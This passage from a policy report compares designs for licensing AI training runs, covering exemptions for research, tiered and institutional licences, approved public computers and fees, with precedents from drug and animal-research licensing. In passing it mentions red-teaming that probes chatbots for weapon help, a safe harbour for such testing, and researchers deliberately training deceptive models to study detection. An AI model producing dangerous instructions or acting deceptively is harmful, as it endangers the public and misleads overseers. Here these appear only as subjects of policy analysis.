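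The recovery also suggests that licences were not the main obstacle. Research on psilocybin has grown rapidly since the mid-2000s, although the drug stayed in Schedule I. Private donors began to pay for trials, and ethics committees became more willing to approve them. The licence may still have made each study slower and more expensive, and kept out scientists without a rich donor or a hospital experienced in such work.

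However, the ACMD's *MDR 2001 Scheduling and its impact upon research* reports that most established research organisations did not find the licence a limitation when the Home Office asked about barriers in 2013. They considered ethics approval and funding more important. This is weak evidence about small groups and newcomers, because the Home Office was asking about its own licences and established organisations are the most likely to have one already.

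Officials have since moved towards the critics' position. The ACMD's *Legitimate use of controlled drugs* (2017) considered a blanket exemption for academic institutions unworkable because it might have unintended consequences. Its *Consideration of barriers to research part 2* (December 2023) proposed letting universities and hospitals treat Schedule 1 drugs as if they were in Schedule 2. The government agreed in July 2025, but only "in principle subject to operational feasibility", as quoted in the Cannabis Industry Council's *Government announces research changes*.

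### What makes a licence workable

The table compares the licences as they apply to a university.

| Licence | Who holds it | What it covers | Official time limit | Evidence on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radioactive materials, Type A | The university | Many users and projects, which its committee approves | None for each project | No before-and-after study |
| US research reactor | The university | One reactor and its operation | None in section 104(c) | Fewer reactors, for several reasons |
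| British animal experiments | The scientist, the project leader and the establishment | A programme of up to five years | 40 or 55 working days for each version | Complaints of delay; fewer procedures, for several reasons |
| US Schedule I drugs | The scientist; since 2025 colleagues can share a registration | Traditionally one protocol at a time | Since 2025, 30 or 45 days for some studies | Expert opinion; before-and-after comparison with other causes |
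| British Schedule 1 drugs | The university or one of its schools | The drugs and activities it names | Often takes months | Expert opinion; an official exercise found little obstruction |

These cases cannot isolate the effect of any one licence feature, because stigma and a lack of money also held back psychedelic research. But they suggest why researchers find some licences much easier to work under than others.

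Who approves each project matters a great deal. A radiation safety committee can visit the laboratory and ask the professor to clarify her proposal. In Britain, the ethical review body for animal research can do the same, but an inspector then assesses the whole application again, and inspectors stopped being assigned to particular establishments in 2021. One risk of local approval is that committee members may be lenient with colleagues who will later judge their projects. Local approval is also easier to accept for radioactive tracers than for AI models, because an accident with tracers would mostly harm people on the campus, whereas a dangerous model could harm people anywhere.

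A licence for a programme saves time only if researchers can change their experiments without going back to the regulator. At the 2024 rate, a British project licence would need about two amendments over five years. The Home Office's *ASRU operational newsletter, September 2025* (2025) says each amendment currently takes up to 40 days, though officials try to handle urgent or very simple ones faster. A licence that described the risks and left the technical details to the laboratory would need fewer amendments, which is roughly what NC3Rs proposes.

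The government has also begun to reduce repeated work in reviewing the most sensitive projects, such as those that would cause severe suffering to dogs or monkeys. The committee that advises ministers on these applications used to examine them one by one. Its chair, Robinson (2026), proposed in the letter *Thematic approach to project licence application review* that it study whole types of experiment instead, and Hanson (2026) accepted the change in a document with the same title. Advice on one type of experiment can now guide many later decisions.

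A deadline helps researchers most when they can start work if the regulator has not answered by then. The HALT Act allows this for scientists who already hold a registration, but new applicants still have to wait for the DEA. In Britain, the deadline applies separately to each version of an application, so a scientist can wait half a year even if the inspector meets every deadline. Even a good deadline is of limited use if a scientist's grant starts before the licence arrives, as the Physiological Society has complained.

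Finally, the burden of a licensing rule should depend on the danger of what it covers. The limits for radioactive materials do this well, because physicists can measure how fast each isotope decays and what its radiation does to the body. Drug schedules match danger poorly. In Britain, heroin is in Schedule 2 because doctors use it as a painkiller, so a university department can keep it for research without a Home Office licence. The department does need a licence for psilocybin, which is far less likely to kill anyone. Nutt and colleagues argue that the original decision to put psychedelics in the strictest international schedule was based on the assumption that they had no medical benefits, and that no process exists for reviewing such decisions.

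This can keep a drug in Schedule 1 because, as the Academy of Medical Sciences points out, scientists can hardly establish a drug's medical value without first doing basic research on it. The Academy wants research value to count as well. It also helped correct a British definition of synthetic cannabinoids so broad that it hindered other research. Government advisers separately proposed an exemption for very small quantities, which would cover a chemist who needs a few milligrams for a test but not someone making enough to sell.

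## Exemptions and licence designs that spare research

Lawmakers can protect research by exempting it from a training licence or by designing a licence that researchers can get without much trouble. Several AI laws already contain exemptions, which depend on who does the work, its purpose, its size, or whether anyone outside the lab can use the result.

### Exemptions in existing laws and proposals

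New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly exempts universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models (New York State Senate, *Section 1426*, 2026). A university that sold a chatbot to hospitals would presumably have to follow the law for that product.

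The same section exempts the Empire AI consortium, through which several New York universities share a computing centre in Buffalo. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (2026) identifies the consortium as part of a state research programme. The consortium's exemption has no "to the extent" limit, so Empire AI might be allowed to train a model for a commercial partner even though Columbia University would not be allowed to do the same work alone.

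The university exemption in New York's RAISE Act makes little practical difference so far, because the law is aimed at frontier models and no university is known to have trained one. The exemption also leaves out universities in other states, even though the law covers models that are merely deployed in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no university exemption.

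In both states, the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties protects start-ups and volunteer groups but may not protect large universities. Stanford and Columbia each take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, research grants and other sources. If California counted that money as revenue, Stanford would face the full duties once it trained a large enough model, while a start-up with sales of $400 million would not.

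One of the two research exemptions in the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It applies to companies as well as universities and can last for the model's lifetime. Biologists could use such a model to study proteins for years without coming under the Act.

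Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on any model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", even if the developer always meant to sell it. Tests in real-world conditions do not qualify. The exclusion is also incomplete, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations, and the developer may learn this before training ends.

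China's 2023 measures on generative AI also base their exemption on release. Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt if they develop or use the technology without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The exemption has no size limit and applies equally to companies and universities.

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would let the international technical body "authorize specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe. A carve-out could allow a supervised run above the 10^24 limit, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States or China could veto any carve-out. Hospitals training a model to read scans might therefore get approval almost automatically, while linguists training an equally large model on endangered languages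 would have to persuade the body's head that their work was safe.

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have not announced any exemption for research. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* mentions none, and says the Act would penalise "any person or entity" that tried to get round the bans. The summary came out before the bill, but neither Stan nor Roll Call reports an exemption in the bill Sanders and Casar introduced.

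Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the pause exempts a medical researcher's work only if it stays below the threshold of 10^25 operations, whatever its purpose. The ban on precursor traits applies even below that threshold, and a research exemption would matter most there.

### Where the tests fail

The image generator Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, would have been hard to classify under any of these tests. Researchers at LMU Munich developed it with the start-up Runway. Stability AI donated the computing power, and the training images came from a dataset compiled by LAION, a German non-profit. Training took about 150,000 A100 chip-hours, or roughly 7 × 10^22 operations assuming 40 per cent utilisation, enough to need approval under MIRI's draft. Anyone could download the model, and Stability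 AI also sold a service based on it.

If a law exempted only universities, a regulator would have to decide who had trained Stable Diffusion. If it chose the university because its researchers had designed the model, any company could avoid a licence by donating chips to a willing professor. But if it chose the company that paid for the chips, a university lab could lose its exemption by accepting an ordinary gift of cloud computing.

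European copyright law lets research organisations copy protected works in order to analyse them, unless a company has decisive influence over the organisation and gets preferential access to its results. In 2024 a Hamburg court let LAION rely on this exception against a photographer who had sued it, partly because he had not shown that any company had both that influence and that access. A licensing law could copy the rule to deny its research exemption to a campus institute if a company controlled the institute and saw its models first. The rule would not exclude the institute if the company got the models at the same time as everyone else.

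An exemption limited to accredited universities would exclude non-profit labs. Ai2 would need a licence, even though it publishes far more about its models than most universities do. Some of its researchers also have posts at the University of Washington, so they could be exempt for their university work but need a licence for their work at Ai2. EleutherAI's volunteers would need one too. Extending the exemption to every non-profit would solve this but create a larger loophole, since OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and kept a non-profit parent as it grew into one of the largest AI companies.

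A test based on purpose works only while the purpose stays the same. A professor could train a model for research, publish a paper about it and then start a company to sell it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 partly addressed this by transferring the developer's duties to whoever acquired full rights to the model. That approach suits safety plans and incident reports, which can begin at any time, but it works less well for a training licence, because the professor has already trained the model when she starts her company. The regulator could still require tests before she sold the model, but it would be too late to decide whether to allow the training.

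Exemptions that end at release suit companies better than academics, who usually want to publish. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. A university lab that shares its weights may therefore lose the Article 2(8) exemption, while a company that experiments in private keeps it.

A release test, which would exempt every model until its release, is also incompatible with a training licence, because nobody would need permission to train a model.

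### Does it matter who trains a model?

Critics of university exemptions can argue that the danger comes from the model, since models with identical weights have identical abilities whether a company or a university trained them. The university's copy might even be easier to steal, because campus networks are open, students and visitors come and go, and academics are used to sharing files. American rules on select agents such as anthrax already apply to universities and companies alike.

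A university has less reason to rush than a company because it isn't competing for customers, and it rarely runs a model for millions of people. It is also more likely to publish its methods, so outsiders can find its mistakes. These differences probably make an accident less likely, but they don't make a capable model any safer once somebody has copied it.

The case for a university exemption also weakens once we consider which training runs it would free. If licences were required only above 10^25 operations, no university model trained so far would need the exemption. It would apply only once a university trained a model large enough to worry lawmakers. At a threshold of 10^22, the exemption would free a great deal of harmless work, but most of that work is harmless because the models are small. Raising the threshold would free the same work and also help Ai2 and small start-ups.

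This argument seems largely right for rules based on size, although legislators might accept a university exemption when they would refuse to raise the threshold. It is much weaker for a ban on models with certain traits. A researcher who trains a deceptive model to learn how to detect deception does exactly what the ban forbids, and the size of her model does not distinguish her from someone with worse intentions. Drug laws let registered scientists possess substances that are illegal for everyone else. An AI law could make a similar exception for registered researchers, with limits on where they keep such models and who can use them.

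### Sorting projects by hazard

A tiered licence places stricter requirements on more dangerous projects. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published model legislation that sorted AI systems into levels of concern and let developers of plainly narrow tools, such as weather forecasting models, apply for an exemption on a short form.

A simple version for training runs might look like this:

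- Below 10^23 operations, a lab would owe the regulator nothing.
- From 10^23 to 10^25, it would notify the regulator before training and perform standard safety tests before publishing the weights.
- Above 10^25, it would need permission to train.
- A project of any size would also need permission if it gave a strong open-weight model a dangerous skill or removed its safeguards.

Such a licence would leave most academic work alone and let officials concentrate on the few projects that might do serious harm. It would treat a university, Ai2 and a start-up alike, so nobody would gain by routing a project through a university. But someone has to maintain the definitions and check how labs classify their own projects, because a lab could avoid a three-month review by describing its project as harmless.

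Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, a tiered licence has to rely on size and stated purpose at first. If the mid-training tests that Smith recommends showed that the model was more capable than expected, the project could then move to a higher tier. This would make the tiers more accurate, but a doctoral student could find halfway through a run that she now needed permission to finish it.

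### Letting a university approve its own projects

Under an institutional licence, the regulator approves the university, and a committee there approves individual projects, much as a radiation safety committee does under a broad-scope licence. A lab that trains forty small models a year could describe them all in one application to the committee. The regulator would inspect the committee's records instead of reading every project plan.

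The committee would need people who understand model evaluation and computer security, as well as some members from outside the university. If it cost $300,000 a year and served 40 labs, each lab's share would be $7,500. A college with only one AI lab would have to pay the whole $300,000 or share a committee with its neighbours. There is a precedent in medicine, where independent ethics boards review many American clinical trials for hospitals that do not want to do it themselves. Ai2 could hold an institutional licence if the law did not restrict such licences to universities, and a volunteer collective could ask a university to sponsor its work.

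Universities might find qualified members more easily than the government would. Smith observes that most people who understand machine learning work for companies or universities, and that the federal government has too few of them.

A campus committee may be lenient, especially since the university benefits from the applicants' grants and publicity. Outside members and random audits would help. It would also help to cap the training compute a committee can approve, perhaps at 10^25 operations, and send larger runs to the national regulator. A local committee seems a reasonable judge of ordinary academic projects, but much less qualified to judge a model near the frontier.

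### Approved public computers

A government could also license the computers used for training. In Smith's example, Microsoft gets a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI applies separately to train a model in one of them. For research, a law could go further and let anyone with an allocation on an approved public machine train models up to a fixed size without another application. In the United States, the approved machines might be those available through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, whose pilot gives researchers access to computing from government agencies and companies.

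The operator of such a machine already knows who its users are. It can count the operations they run, stop a job and, if necessary, keep the weights on site. Small labs would get much better security than they could afford themselves.

An approved public centre would be especially useful under MIRI's draft, because Scher and colleagues count three servers with eight H100s each as one monitored cluster if they are in the same building. A computer science department could come under international monitoring even if none of its groups owned more than eight chips. If one group moved its work to the centre and gave up its server, the others would have 16 chips between them, which the draft allows without monitoring.

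The government would have to pay for enough chips, and researchers would have to queue for them. More worryingly, the officials who allocate computing time would also decide whose research was legal. A team could lose its only lawful place to train because Congress cut a budget or a reviewer found its topic uninteresting. Public machines would be safer as an additional option, with ordinary licences still available to groups that own their chips.

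### Access to company models

Many researchers want to study a frontier model without training one. Vetted access would let them examine a company's model more closely than ordinary customers can. They might be able to study its internal activity, earlier snapshots or a version without safeguards. The company would have to provide secure facilities and engineers' time, and each person given access would make a leak slightly more likely.

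If companies choose the researchers, they may prefer friendly ones. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers qualify for access to data from large online platforms. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. The platform must then normally provide the data they need. An AI law could use the same procedure, though it would again exclude researchers without an institution. Even generous access would not replace experiments like *Deep Ignorance*, which require training models from scratch.

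People who test models without special access may break a company's terms of service by, for example, asking a chatbot to help make a weapon to see whether it will. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the risk of account suspension or a lawsuit discourages researchers from doing this work. They asked companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules on disclosing what they found. The technical safe harbour would protect them from having their accounts suspended, with independent reviewers to help decide who qualified and a way to appeal.

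Their follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), adds a system for handling the results. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, companies would run programmes to receive the reports, and a shared centre would pass the reports on to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. These measures would cost very little compared with public computing, and would directly reduce the chilling effect because researchers would know beforehand what they were allowed to do.

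Criminals could call themselves researchers to claim the protection of a safe harbour. A safe harbour can partly address this by considering conduct, such as whether the person reported the flaw promptly and avoided harming real users. But conduct is judged afterwards, which is too late if the person has already obtained dangerous instructions. Requiring registration beforehand would be sensible for the most dangerous topics.

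A company's promise also cannot stop a prosecutor or a third party from taking action, so complete protection would require legislation. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for people who bypass controls on AI models to test them. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, not copyright law. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar ban on possessing systems with precursor traits, researchers would also need protection from criminal charges. None of these safe harbours would permit anyone to train a model.

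### Fees and deadlines

A regulator could also charge small labs less. The US patent office gives universities and small businesses a 60 per cent discount on most fees, and gives some inventors an 80 per cent discount. If a licence cost 0.1 per cent of the holder's annual research budget, a lab with $800,000 would pay $800, and a company with $10 billion would pay $10 million. The law would have to combine the research budgets of parent companies and affiliates, or large companies would apply through small subsidiaries.

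In the hypothetical compliance budget for a small lab, most of the $130,000 was for staff, testing and legal advice, so even a free licence would leave most of the cost in place. Standard forms and free government testing would probably help more. A regulator that gets most of its money from a few large companies may also be reluctant to upset them. Critics make this complaint about the Food and Drug Administration, which gets nearly half its budget from industry fees.

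Decision deadlines place no burden on applicants, but the regulator has to hire enough people to meet them. Smith suggests that speed may be the most important attribute of an AI regulator, because the technology changes so quickly. Delays may continue even if silence after the deadline counts as approval. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues also require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, so an inspector who did nothing could delay a training run regardless of the technical body's deadline.

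Automatic approval is hard to defend for the largest runs, because an overworked regulator might let a dangerous one through, and a company could make that more likely by submitting many applications at once. It is easier to accept for smaller runs, where a mistake would do less damage. The law should also limit how often officials can restart the review period by asking for a revised application. Such requests cause a large part of the delay in British animal licensing.

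### Three projects under four designs

The differences between these designs are easier to see with three invented projects:

- A university group trains a model on eight H100s for 60 days, using about 1.6 × 10^22 operations.
- A national consortium, made up of two universities, a public computing centre and a chip company, uses 6 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Apertus.
- A start-up with no university partner uses 2 × 10^25.

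At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, the computing would cost about $23,000, $8.4 million and $28 million.

Under the flat licence, every run above 10^22 operations needs the same application and a 90-day review. The university exemption applies the same licence to everyone except accredited universities doing academic research. The tiered licence follows the scheme above. Under the institutional licence, every run above 10^22 needs approval, but a university's committee can approve runs up to 10^25, in 14 days for small runs and 30 for large ones. These waiting times are all assumptions.

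| Design | University group | National consortium | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | Apply; wait 90 days | Apply; wait 90 days | Apply; wait 90 days |
| University exemption | Exempt | Probably apply and wait 90 days, because two partners are not universities | Apply; wait 90 days |
| Tiered licence | No duty | Notify, then train; test before publishing weights | Apply; wait 90 days |
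| Institutional licence | Campus committee; 14 days | Lead university's committee; 30 days | Apply to the regulator; wait 90 days |

The flat licence is worst for the university group. If compliance cost every applicant $130,000, the group would pay nearly six times as much for compliance as for computing. The review would also last longer than the training. The same amount would add about 1.5 per cent to the consortium's computing bill and 0.5 per cent to the start-up's.

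The university exemption fully solves the group's problem but may not help the consortium. To qualify, the consortium could drop the chip company and the public computing centre from the project on paper while still using their engineers and machines. The start-up could similarly pay a university to act as the official developer. A regulator would then spend much of its time investigating who had really trained each model.

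The tiered licence works well for both academic projects, but the consortium could still spend $8.4 million on training and then fail the tests it must pass before publishing the weights. The university group would have to apply and wait 90 days, like the start-up, if it changed its topic and used the same eight chips to teach a strong open-weight model to break into computers.

The institutional licence would delay the university group by two weeks, which seems tolerable if the committee's other work pays for most of its costs. The licence is less convincing for the consortium, because the lead university would be reviewing its own most prestigious AI project. The regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by appointing some of the reviewers for any run above 10^24 operations. A government could also combine the two designs, using tiers to decide which projects need approval and campus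 committees to approve the less dangerous ones.

The start-up has to apply and wait 90 days under all four designs, so it would benefit more from a faster regulator or lower compliance costs than from a different type of licence. If the law instead had a $500 million revenue threshold like New York's and California's, the start-up would probably be exempt from the main duties. The two universities in the consortium might still be covered, even though their model would be less than a third the size of the start-up's.
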